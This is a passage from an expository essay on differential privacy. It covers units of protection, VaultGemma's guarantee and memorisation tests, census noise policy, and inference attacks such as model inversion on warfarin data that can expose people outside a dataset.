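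Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, identify two assumptions that make such a reading valid. One is that the observer already knows every record except the target's, and the other is that people's records are independent, so that one person's record carries no information about anyone else's. Either assumption ensures that the observer would learn nothing new about the target from a release made without the target's record. The observer's belief after that release would be the same as before it, so comparing beliefs before and after the actual release amounts to comparing the worlds with and without the target's record.

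The founding paper of 2006 relied on the first assumption. According to Kasiviswanathan and Smith, it proved a before-and-after guarantee for "informed" observers, who are certain of every record but one. Kazan and colleagues make the same assumption because they think it gives the most intuitive explanations. In their main example, employees tell a company whether they feel supported by their manager, and the manager receives a noisy count of the answers. One employee is afraid of being the only person to say no. If the manager knows that everyone else said yes, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this employee said no, a count published at ε = 0.1 will leave that estimate between 47.5% and 52.5%.

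A manager who knows little about the staff can learn more from the published count than one who already knows everyone else's answers. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, and the manager has no idea how many feel unsupported. The published count shows that about 900 do, so the manager's belief that any particular employee feels unsupported rises from 50% to about 90%. It rises just as much for an employee who was on leave and never answered the survey. A manager who knew everyone else's answers would have learned nothing new about the staff in general.

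A proof can also rely on an unstated assumption about the other records. In *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, Gong and Meng (2020) state a theorem that, for every prior belief an analyst might hold about a person's record, the posterior lies within a factor of e^ε of the prior. Their proof compares the probability of a release given one value of the record with its probability given another, and takes the ratio to be at most e^ε. Differential privacy guarantees this when all the other records stay the same. But for the uninformed manager, learning that one employee feels unsupported makes it more likely that colleagues do too, so the two probabilities differ in what they assume about the colleagues as well as about that employee. The theorem holds if the analyst's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the record in question.

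Kazan and colleagues do not consider any one reading best for every purpose, and they note that independence would be a poor assumption for data on a contagious disease. The comparison of two worlds requires no such assumption, so it holds for every prior belief. But it does not limit the total change in an observer's beliefs. For the employee on leave, the guarantee covers none of the rise from 50% to 90%.

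## What a release must get right for the guarantee to hold

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a release, and the limit holds for every observer. For this to be true, the curator must choose a unit of protection that fits the data, track the total privacy loss across releases, run code that matches the proof, and publish no exact figures from the same records. These conditions also matter to people outside the dataset when other people's records describe them, because any protection they get comes from the protection of those records.

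### Friendships and contact lists

In a social network, people are nodes and friendships are edges, and a curator can protect either. Neighbouring datasets differ in one friendship under edge protection, and in one person and all of that person's friendships under node protection.

Suppose a curator publishes the number of friendships in a network of 1,000 people and 10,000 friendships at ε = 0.1. One friendship changes the count by 1, so edge protection needs Laplace noise of scale 10, an error of about 0.1%. That hides whether any two people are friends, but it protects a woman with 200 friends much less. Removing her removes 200 edges, so the guarantee allows a published result to be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely with her friendships as without them.

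Node protection would give her a limit of e^0.1, but one person could have up to 999 friends, so the noise would need a scale of 9,990, which is as large as the count itself. If the platform capped everyone at 50 friends, a scale of 500 would be enough, for an error of about 5%. Even then, the limit would not cover friendships between other people that formed because of hers.

Someone who never joined a network can still appear in its data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites the "shadow profiles" that Facebook built of people who had no account and had volunteered nothing. Suppose the users of a messaging app upload their address books, and 150 of those address books include the number of a man who has no account. The obvious unit of protection is the account, but removing one account removes only one of his 150 entries. If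 ε = 0.1 for each account, the privacy loss across all his entries can be up to 15, which means they can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^15, or about 3.3 million.

The curator could instead treat every phone number as a node, whether or not its owner has an account. Neighbouring datasets would then differ in one number and every entry that contains it, and the man would have the same ε as any user. So the guarantee can cover a non-member, provided that the curator can find every mention of him in the data and is willing to add the extra noise.

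### Text that other people wrote

Finding those places is fairly easy with phone numbers and very hard with ordinary prose. Language models learn to predict text from huge collections of it and sometimes repeat passages word for word. Writing about these models, Brown and colleagues object that differential privacy requires a curator to decide where one record ends and the next begins, and private information in text has no such boundaries.

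In one paper's main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce in a separate conversation. Removing Alice's messages from the data leaves Bob's question, which reveals the divorce to anyone who understands why people discuss custody. Removing the whole conversation still leaves what Bob told Charlie. A model could therefore learn about the divorce even if the curator protected everything Alice wrote and every conversation she took part in.

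A message may be about someone who has no connection with the dataset. The Enron corpus is a public collection of emails from the failed energy company. In one of them, Brown and colleagues found, an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work there, to arrange insurance. They also mention "whisper networks", in which hundreds of people may warn one another about someone outside the group.

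These cases weaken the guarantee to different degrees. If the wife's number appears in a single email, protecting each email gives her a limit of e^ε, the same as its author. Alice's divorce might appear in three people's messages, which at ε = 0.1 makes the limit e^0.3, or 1.35. The guarantee offers little protection for secrets that many people share. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publishing anything, and for 300 people the limit at the same ε is e^30.

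Brown and colleagues argue that a secret can remain sensitive no matter how many people know it. For example, hundreds of employees may know a company's credit card number. Differential privacy does not prevent the release of such secrets because it does not distinguish them from learned patterns.

They do not dispute the mathematics, and accept that training a model with differential privacy is better than training it without. They also note that actual leakage is usually smaller than the proven limit. They would like each secret to be protected however many records contain it, but this would require someone to identify every secret and everything that alludes to it. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public, and adapt them to private text only on the user's own device. This would keep the Enron email out of the training data,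 but it would not protect everyone whom other people write about. For example, an author may intend a memoir for the public when a former husband who appears in it would prefer that it stay private.

*It's My Data Too* (2025) offers a partial answer by letting one piece of text belong to several people. For each email, the curator lists the people whose private information it may contain, such as the sender and the recipients. Neighbouring datasets then differ in all the emails that list one person. Protecting single emails would be too weak, because the same secret may occur in several. Listing only the sender would leave the recipients out.

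To train a model under this definition, the curator keeps at most k emails per person and adds enough noise to hide k emails changing together. With k = 10 and a loss of 0.1 per email, each person's total loss is at most 1. The cap is awkward to apply because an email to 20 people counts toward the limit of ten for each of them. Some methods reduce the noise needed by dividing the data into separate groups, but all of a person's emails would have to be in the same group. If every pair of colleagues shares an email, that puts the entire company in one group. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) proposes a way of drawing examples at random that avoids this requirement.

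A curator can list the people an email mentions as well as those who sent or received it. The Enron employee's wife would then have her own limit. But the curator would first have to recognise her in a phrase like "my wife", which is the difficulty Brown and colleagues described.

Practice lags behind these proposals. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with differential privacy, notes that most papers on artificial text do not discuss the unit of protection, which suggests that they protect single examples. It recommends protecting all of a user's text where secrets belong to one user, but warns that this fails when, for instance, many people paste the same secret document into a chatbot. *PIMENTO* (2026), a proposal for querying text, combines differential privacy with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether information is proper to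 share depends on whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and on what terms.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, at the time the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 750 words of English, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

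In the announcement, *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna write that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", since its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence. If many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user's data, rather than each sequence, would be better wherever a developer can match text to users.

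"Essentially does not know" overstates what the formula guarantees. At ε = 2, if a model trained without a sequence has a 1% chance of giving some answer, a model trained with it could have up to a 7.4% chance. If the fact appears in two sequences, the limit rises to 55%, and with three it reaches 99.8%. These are worst cases, and the noise in training probably protects most facts better than this, but the formal guarantee offers almost no protection once a fact appears in as few as three sequences.

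A dataset divided into sequences of text has no members in the usual sense, because its units are not people. The guarantee treats a blogger whose posts fill 50 sequences the same as a person who has never been online but is described in 50 sequences. For both, the strength of the protection depends on how many sequences contain the relevant information.

How Google prepared the text affects that number. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state in the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the developers combined short documents into one sequence and split long ones. They also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately. A court judgment of 10,000 tokens that names the same witness throughout fills about ten sequences, for a loss of 20, and seven copies would raise the loss to 140. For most sources, the developers included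 each document fewer than three times.

The noise greatly reduced VaultGemma's general knowledge, but the model still learned some facts that occur in many places. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and 6.0% for GPT-2, an older model.

Google also tested whether the model repeated its training text. The developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed for small differences. Most of these samples probably occurred only once in the training data, and the guarantee is strongest for such text.

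Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on text that had probably occurred more often. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which had a similar training recipe without the noise, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

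The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, for five copies of a sequence. It is not a precise measure of how much the noise helped. Google has not released the training data, so the researchers could not check that these passages were in it. Gemma 2 2B is also about twice the size of VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", filling in common first names. Two of the model's answers included details that a web search matched to real people, one of them an employee of a London council. They say this is not proof of memorisation. But an employee's name and work address are the kind of information that other people publish on several pages, and protection for single sequences does not cover information repeated in this way.

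### Losses across databases

Even with a well-chosen unit, the privacy losses from separate releases add up, including releases from different databases. If three hospitals each publish statistics at ε = 0.5, a patient whose record is in all three databases has a total loss of up to 1.5. Each hospital can correctly report 0.5 and may not know about the other releases.

When other people's records describe someone, the number of those records also matters. The invented figures below are for a woman who has no record of her own in any of the three databases.

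| Database | Records that describe her | ε per record | Her loss from one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address books in a messaging app | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Mailboxes at an email provider | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Relatives' hospital records, with family history | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 55 | | 5.8 |

The combined limit is e^5.8, or about 330. If each organisation published new figures every month, the total privacy loss after a year would be almost 70, which rules out nothing. Signing up for the messaging app would not help her, because the 40 address books would still contain her number. A curator can cap the loss from its own data and stop publishing when it reaches the cap. Nobody caps a person's total loss across every database that mentions her, and she could not find out what that total was.

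Learned patterns are not part of this sum, and no total of ε limits what an observer can infer from them.

### Faulty code

The proof assumes ideal noise, which software may fail to produce. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a careless program may produce some figures from a true count of 38 that it could never produce from 37, and a reader who sees one of those figures can rule out 37. If a program adds the same random number to two totals, subtracting one from the other removes the noise. In training a language model, the calculation of ε may assume that every example has an independent chance of entering each batch, while the code works through a shuffled list. Faults like these expose the people mentioned in a record as well as its owner. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that supplies noise, batch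 selection, privacy accounting and auditing tools. Google used parts of it for VaultGemma.

### Exact figures beside noisy ones

An exact figure has no finite ε, because changing one record can make a possible output impossible. Publishing an exact figure can also undo the protection of noisy figures from the same data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" demonstrates this with a table that sorts people into k categories.

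The curator publishes a count for each of k categories with Laplace noise of scale 10. Since each person is in only one category, the whole table has a privacy loss of 0.1. Each count has a variance of 200, so its typical error is about 14. But the curator has also published the k − 1 exact sums of adjacent categories (the first plus the second, the second plus the third, and so on).

Suppose there are four categories, and the exact sums of adjacent counts are 42, 37 and 28. These sums do not determine any of the counts, since the first could be anything from 5 to 33. But anyone who knew one count could work out the other three, so each of the four noisy counts gives a separate estimate of the first.

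| Category | True count | Noisy count | Estimate of the first count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Second | 30 | 36 | 42 − 36 = 6 |
| Third | 7 | 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Fourth | 21 | 17 | 33 − 17 = 16 |

The average of the four estimates is 12.5, close to the true count of 12. That is partly luck, because averaging four estimates only halves the typical error, to about 7. With 10,000 categories, averaging cuts the variance from 200 to 0.02 and the typical error to 0.14. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number then gives the true count more than 99.9% of the time, and the other 9,999 counts can be calculated from the exact sums.

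Group privacy explains the failure. If the first count goes up by one, the second must go down by one to preserve their sum, the third must go up, and so on to the end of the table. The exact sums therefore rule out every table that differs by only one record, which is the difference the noise hides. Any two different tables that fit the sums differ by at least 10,000 records, and the group privacy limit for that difference at ε = 0.1 is e^1000.

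Recovering the counts can expose people who are not in the table. If a school groups its pupils by a parent's illness, an observer who recovers the counts and knows every pupil's group except one can work out which illness that pupil's parent has.

### The exact totals in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau published exact state populations, which determine seats in Congress, but added noise to the more detailed data used to draw voting districts (Georgetown CCF, *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data*, 2026). *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) notes that every census has had such exact figures, known as invariants, because of legal and constitutional requirements. Invariants receive no protection, so an accurate statement of the 2020 guarantee has to list them.

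Publishing exact state totals changes which datasets count as neighbours. In their 2022 analysis of the census guarantees, Kifer and colleagues replace the record of an example respondent, Jessie, with another person's, so the national population stays the same. To keep the state totals the same too, the replacement must live in Jessie's state. The guarantee can then limit what her record reveals about her age, race or neighbourhood, but it does not hide her state. An observer who somehow knew about every other resident of Ohio could tell from the exact total whether the census had counted her there.

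The state totals weaken privacy far less than the sums in Kifer and Machanavajjhala's table, because they do not link the counts into a chain. If each county's count had independent noise with a variance of 200, knowing the exact state total would reduce that variance only to about 198 in Ohio, which has 88 counties, and to about 133 in Delaware, which has three. The bureau's actual noise was more complicated, but one exact total for a state cannot reveal the counts for all the places inside it.

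Kifer and colleagues also argue that no single number sums up the protection, because the limit can differ depending on what an observer wants to infer. A person's exact age and the broad area where they live, for example, may be protected to different degrees. They also assume that each person has exactly one record, which fits a census better than email. One householder can fill in the census form for everyone at an address, but each person gets a record, so a lodger who never saw the form is still in the dataset and has their own limit.

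The people outside a census are mainly those it missed, and the published figures describe their neighbourhoods just as they describe Jessie's.

### The ban on noise

Alabama, backed by 16 other states, sued in March 2021 to keep noise out of the census redistricting data. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the case was dropped and that states drew voting districts with the noisy figures. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by one of President Trump's senior aides, sued to force the release of new census results, even though the state population counts had never contained noise.

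On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which it oversees, from adding noise to their statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), requires them to prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

The order makes "accurate and objective information" the primary objective and gives no other argument against noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, adds that people had become concerned that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. This is reasonable, since anyone can see when a table gives a range or leaves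 a cell blank, whereas a noisy count looks like an ordinary one.

It is unclear whether the new figures will be more accurate. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. For example, rounding a count to the nearest 100 changes it by about 25 on average, while adding Laplace noise of scale 10 changes it by 10 on average.

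Rounding also doesn't provide the kind of limit that differential privacy does, because a person's protection depends on the total of the other records. If an observer knows that a count is 44 without a particular woman and 45 with her, and the bureau rounds to the nearest ten, a published figure of 40 shows that she is not included, and a figure of 50 shows that she is. If the count without her had been 41, rounding would have hidden her completely.

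Combining categories can also fail to protect individual figures. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open statement with many co-signers, describes a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of employees at each business would break the law, so the bureau publishes only combined totals. Suppose, using invented figures, that the totals are 20 for the businesses in North Bend, 30 for those in South Bend, 23 for the two breweries and 27 for the two bottlers. The North Bend brewery could then have any number of employees from 0 to 20. But if another table shows that the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, have 35 employees between them, the brewery must have 14. As in Kifer and Machanavajjhala's table, no single total reveals the figure, but the totals together do.

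Readers can use the same arithmetic to learn about people who never answered a survey. If the bureau published payroll totals this way and one of the businesses had a single employee, readers could work out that employee's pay, even though only the employer reported it.

Dwork and the co-signers also raise a legal objection. The Census Act forbids publications from which readers could identify the data an individual supplied, and they argue that the bureau cannot comply using coarsening alone and still publish useful detail. They attribute the order to political interests, and cite a think tank, founded by the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship. The order mentions no such purpose. It states that the policy does not override any law, so the bureau would have to withhold any table that coarsening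 cannot protect well enough. Desfontaines likewise argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away one method does not remove the trade-off between detail and confidentiality.

Some of the lost detail is already measurable. Georgetown CCF's *Change to census data processing methods threatens health policy research* (2026) cites a Census Bureau simulation in which the bureau could release only 10% of the data in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators without noise. The ban also covers swapping, the exchange of records between similar households that the bureau used in the censuses from 1990 to 2010, so it cannot return to that method. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reported that bureau officials conceded in August that the rule would make some data impossible to publish.

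Publishing less detail could benefit some people outside the data. If the bureau stops publishing figures for small areas, readers will learn less about a resident whom the census missed. The remaining figures will still show broad patterns, though, and one national figure is enough for an inference like the one about Terry Gross's height. The bureau will also no longer be able to state an ε for people described in someone else's answers.

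The ban does not affect figures the bureau has already published, including those from the 2020 census. Outside researchers using its confidential data and staff writing working papers may still use noise. In August the bureau was drafting detailed guidelines and planned to release a trial dataset for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It expected to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. APDU reported that the bureau had delayed the survey's one-year data indefinitely. Hardy (2026) published the transcript of a panel on the census in *Counted* on 20 October 2026. By then, the White House budget office was also reviewing a citizenship question for 2030, and the deadline for public comments had passed a week earlier.

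## What patterns learned from others reveal about people outside the data

A release can expose people whom no record in the dataset describes, even when the curator chooses a suitable unit of protection, counts every privacy loss and runs correct code. This happens because patterns learned from the data can also apply to people outside it. For example, if an organisation fits a statistical model to its members' data, an observer can enter what is publicly known about a non-member and get a guess at something the observer did not know.

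### Why noise does not stop the guess

Suppose a clinic publishes the share of its patients on a low dose of some drug who carry a certain gene variant, and the true share is 80% (an invented figure). An observer knows that a stranger who never visited the clinic also takes a low dose. The observer could previously only guess at random whether the stranger has the variant, but can now guess that they do and be right 80% of the time.

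Now the clinic adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the count, which gives ε = 0.1 if the number of low-dose patients is public.

| Low-dose patients in the data | Typical error the noise adds to the published share | Chance that the guess about the stranger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71 percentage points | 63.5% |
| 100 | 14 points | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 80.0% |

Each patient has the same guarantee in every row. The stranger has some protection in the first row, but only because the clinic's own researchers would often get the pattern wrong too.

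The same thing happens in models with many inputs. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, studied models that a computer fits by minimising a score, which is the average error over n records plus a penalty for large coefficients. Let u and v be the coefficients it finds before and after one record changes. Only one of the n terms in the average is different, so the scores of u and v on the same data can differ by at most 2ρ‖u − v‖/n, where ρ is the fastest rate at which one record's error can change as the coefficients move. The penalty, of strength λ, makes the score rise by at least (λ/2)‖u − v‖² away from the best coefficients. Together these give

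‖u − v‖ ≤ 4ρ/(λn).

The noise has to be large enough to hide a difference of this size. With λ and ε fixed, ten times as many records therefore allow noise a tenth as large. The coefficients become more accurate, and so do guesses about anyone who fits the pattern.

### The warfarin study

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), using medical data from patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients; too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over several weeks. An international consortium had gathered data from 21 sites in nine countries on patients' age, height, weight, race, other medicines, variants of two genes and eventual stable dose. It used the data to fit a linear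 model that predicts the dose. Medical researchers often publish models like this one while keeping the patients' records confidential.

Fredrikson and colleagues ran the model backwards, which they called model inversion. Their observer knows a patient's stable dose and some background details, how common each attribute is, and how large the model's errors usually are. The observer then does the following:

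1. List every combination of the attributes that are still unknown, including each possible genotype.
2. Run each combination through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give a combination more weight if its attributes are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real one.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the largest total.

The researchers fitted the model to 2,644 patients and held back another 853. For the gene VKORC1, which has three possible genotypes, always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time. Model inversion was right up to 58% of the time, five percentage points short of a model trained specifically to predict the genotype. For the other gene, CYP2C9, model inversion did no better than guessing the most common genotype, because a linear model captures too little of the link between that gene and the rest of the data.

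The researchers then trained differentially private versions using the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the formula that the regression minimises. At ε = 1, guesses at VKORC1 beat the 36% baseline by only five percentage points, but at ε = 20 they were nearly as accurate as without noise. The researchers also simulated a 90-day clinical trial to see how the noise would affect patients. For ε of 5 or less, the risk of death and other bad outcomes was up to 1.26 times the risk under the usual fixed starting dose. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson describes the ideal as much poorer guesses at genotypes with no added danger to patients, which none of the ε values they tried achieved.

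These results seemed to show that a small ε protects genotypes. A year later, Wu and colleagues used the same data with a less wasteful mechanism, which adds noise to the finished coefficients, and measured the attack on the held-out patients.

| Mechanism, both at ε = 0.2 | Mean squared error in the predicted dose | Correct guesses at non-members' VKORC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional mechanism | 22.57 | 35% |
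| Noise added to the coefficients | 1.82 | 45% |

Non-members became easier to guess about, even though members had the same ε in both cases. Non-members had been protected before because the model was so poor that an observer could have done about as well by always guessing the most common genotype. The second row describes an idealised version, whose settings the researchers tuned on the confidential data without counting the privacy loss. A version with settings fixed in advance gave very similar results. More training data also made non-members easier to guess about. At ε = 0.5, a third version predicted 36% of genotypes correctly with a tenth of the available training data, and 40% with nine-tenths.

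Wu and colleagues also argue that this must happen in general, but they assume that an attack improves as a model approaches the best possible one. That assumption is plausible for genes that affect the dose but would not hold for a trait unrelated to what the model predicts.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to work of this kind in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists the post directly after the warfarin study, as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites it for the view that inferences from statistical patterns are just "science" and no threat to privacy. The link between VKORC1 and warfarin is a fact of human biology, and the model would contain it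 whichever patients had taken part.

### Counting only what membership adds

One can test this reply by running the same attack on people whose records the model never used. Fredrikson and colleagues had already done this for the model without noise, and they guessed VKORC1 correctly three percentage points less often for these patients than for those whose records the model had used.

| Whose genotype the observer guesses | Correct guesses |
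|---|---|
| Anyone, by naming the most common genotype | 36% |
| A non-member, using the model | about 55% |
| A member, using the model | 58% |

So about 19 of the 22 points that the model added had nothing to do with membership. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) concludes that only the remaining three could count as a leak, and dismisses those as negligible. The gap is small, but it was not a fluke, since Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 different splits of the patients and on average still guessed better for members. With the functional mechanism at ε = 1 or less, they could no longer detect a gap, as one would expect from the guarantee.

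Francis and Wagner turn the comparison into a general test. The curator removes some people from the original data, fits an ordinary model to everyone else, and uses it to predict a sensitive attribute of those removed. The share of predictions that are correct, or precision, is the baseline. An attack on the anonymised release then has to do better than this, for the same people and with the same background knowledge. They score it as

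(attack precision − baseline precision) ÷ (1 − baseline precision).

An attack with 75% precision against a 50% baseline scores 0.5, and so does one with 97% precision against a 94% baseline, because each achieves half of the possible improvement.

Predictions about people outside the data can have a very high baseline precision. Francis and Wagner removed 3,039 customers from a dataset of 10,127 bank customers and predicted their attributes from the remaining records. They reached perfect precision for four of six attributes when they made predictions only where the model was most confident. An attack with perfect precision may therefore reveal nothing specific to the people in the dataset.

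The test assumes that the people removed are independent of those who remain. It also treats every inference about non-members as allowed, so it cannot measure how much a release exposes them. For customers' revolving balances, a model fitted to the original data predicted nearly all the missing values to within 5%, while a model fitted to an artificial version of the data did so for only about 20%. Francis and Wagner point out that a curator who knew the higher baseline might see room to weaken the anonymisation and publish more useful data. That would make non-members' balances easier to predict, even though members would lose little privacy by that standard.

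### The attack on the 2010 census

Francis and Wagner apply the same reasoning to a far more consequential attack, which led the Census Bureau to redesign its protections for the 2020 census. Bureau staff took the tables published for each census block and had a computer search for individual records that would add up to them. They then matched these records by block, age and sex to lists of names and addresses to infer the race and ethnicity of named people. The inferences were correct 38% of the time with publicly available lists and 75% of the time with the bureau's own, more accurate lists.

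In 2022 Francis showed that an observer could match the accuracy of the bureau's attack without reconstructing any records. Neighbours in a block tend to be of the same race and ethnicity, so guessing the majority group for everyone was also correct 75% of the time. This method covered 98% of people, compared with 64% for the attack, and did not require anyone's age or sex. It worked equally well on the bureau's new differentially private data.

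According to Francis and Wagner, the bureau's researchers accepted that guessing the majority is not a breach, designed a new attack, and reported its results separately for people outside their block's majority. The new attack was right 95% of the time for people who were the only person of their sex and age band in a block where the tables fitted just one set of records. That came to about 908,000 people, or 0.3% of the population, when the attack used public lists, and 3.3 million when it used perfect ones. Francis and Wagner agree that this is a real vulnerability but doubt that it poses much risk.

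If the census missed someone, its tables contain no record of that person to reconstruct, but an observer can still assume that they are the same race as their neighbours. That assumption will be wrong more often if people the census misses tend to differ from those around them.

### What the model adds to what an observer knows

A non-member baseline separates members from non-members, but does not show whether the observer learned anything new from the model. Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in survey data, predicting missing answers from the available ones. An observer with a sample of similar records can predict unknown facts about a stranger in the same way, without using the model.

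Jayaraman and Evans measured the difference. Their observer tried to pick out Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the records in a Texas hospital dataset. The observer had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records from the same population. In some tests the observer could also query a model trained on other patients' records, and in others the observer could examine the model's individual neurons, the units inside it that respond to features of the input. The table gives the share of the observer's 100 most confident guesses that were correct.

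| What the observer had | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Records and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Records and the model's neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The model gave almost no help to an observer with 5,000 records. An observer with only 50 records did no better than chance without the model, and about twice as well with full access to it. Jayaraman and Evans repeated several earlier attacks and found them less accurate than always guessing the most common value. Those attacks seem to have succeeded mainly through imputation.

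Training with differential privacy (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵) made no clear difference. The figures in the bottom row became 62%, 57% and 52%, all within the range of random variation. When the observer relied on the neurons alone, 49% of guesses about members and 48% of guesses about non-members were correct, so the guarantee had worked in the sense that membership hardly affected accuracy.

Removing patients' records from the training data did not help much either. Jayaraman and Evans identified the Hispanic patients whom the model exposed most, those whose ethnicity could be inferred from its neurons but not by imputation. A typical run had about 39 such patients. After the researchers deleted their records and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, along with 11 others who had not been exposed before.

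Language models allow similar guesses from a stranger's own writing. Suppose a woman mentions in an anonymous post that she sat the Leaving Cert, Ireland's final school exam, in 2009. Most pupils take it at 17 or 18, so a model can infer that she grew up in Ireland and is now about 35. The model can do this without any training text about her, using facts about Irish schools that appear in thousands of documents. Protection for single sequences, as in VaultGemma, is not meant to hide facts that common. The ε from training does not cover her post either, because the post is in the observer's prompt and not in the training data.

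### Whether the inference violates privacy

Both sides in this dispute can accept that such guesses may hurt people. Francis and Wagner accept that a smoker can pay higher premiums because of a study of other people, but they deny that the dataset has violated the smoker's privacy.

The main argument for their position is that a rule against such inferences would forbid science. In the warfarin model, the link that reveals a patient's genotype also helps a doctor choose a safe dose. A broad definition of privacy also leads to bad measurement. If 80% of computer scientists are men, an observer who guesses that every computer scientist is male will be right 80% of the time, and Francis and Wagner object to counting that as a loss of anonymity. An agency that did count it might add noise or withhold data to hide a pattern it had meant to publish.

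Jayaraman and Evans answer that the appeal to science works only when the pattern is already public. If it is not, as with their observer who had 50 records, releasing a model lets people infer things about strangers that they could not infer before. But novelty cannot be the only test, because the purpose of research is to find new patterns. Observers could learn more from the first study to link VKORC1 to warfarin doses than from any later one, and that study also did more for patients.

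The other objection concerns consent. Members of a study agreed to take part, but people outside it were never asked and have no data to withdraw. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff says that others violate a person's "predictive privacy" when they use many people's data to predict sensitive facts about that person, against the person's will or without their knowledge. Advocates of group privacy, including Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, argue that groups can have privacy interests beyond those of their individual members. Such a group may exist only because an algorithm sorted people into it, and its members may not know they belong. On either view, asking whether one person's record made a difference does not address the problem.

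The argument from science is a strong reason not to expect a privacy mechanism to suppress patterns, but a much weaker reason to let anyone apply them to anyone. Critics of inference can ask for limits on how patterns are used without requiring consent from everyone to whom a pattern applies. That requirement would let any one person veto a medical study, and people not yet born could never agree. Society could let doctors use a predicted genotype but forbid insurers from using it. Jayaraman and Evans suggest limiting access to models, or finding technical ways to limit what the models disclose. Fredrikson and colleagues also say that strict control over access may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict. A hospital could run the warfarin model for its own doctors without publishing the coefficients, although other researchers would then find the model harder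 to check.

Data protection law covers some inferred traits, mostly once someone applies a pattern to a particular person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Francis and Wagner take it as self-evident that, under this definition, a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it. But when an insurer uses a model to estimate a named customer's risk, the estimate is information relating to that customer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules for sensitive data cover details from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation. The case concerned the names of officials' partners, which support a far more certain deduction than a statistical model does, so the ruling does not settle how those rules treat a guess that is right 55% of the time. California's consumer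 privacy law expressly counts inferences used to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. Neither law gives people a general right to stop others from learning a pattern that applies to them.

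## How correlated records multiply the leak

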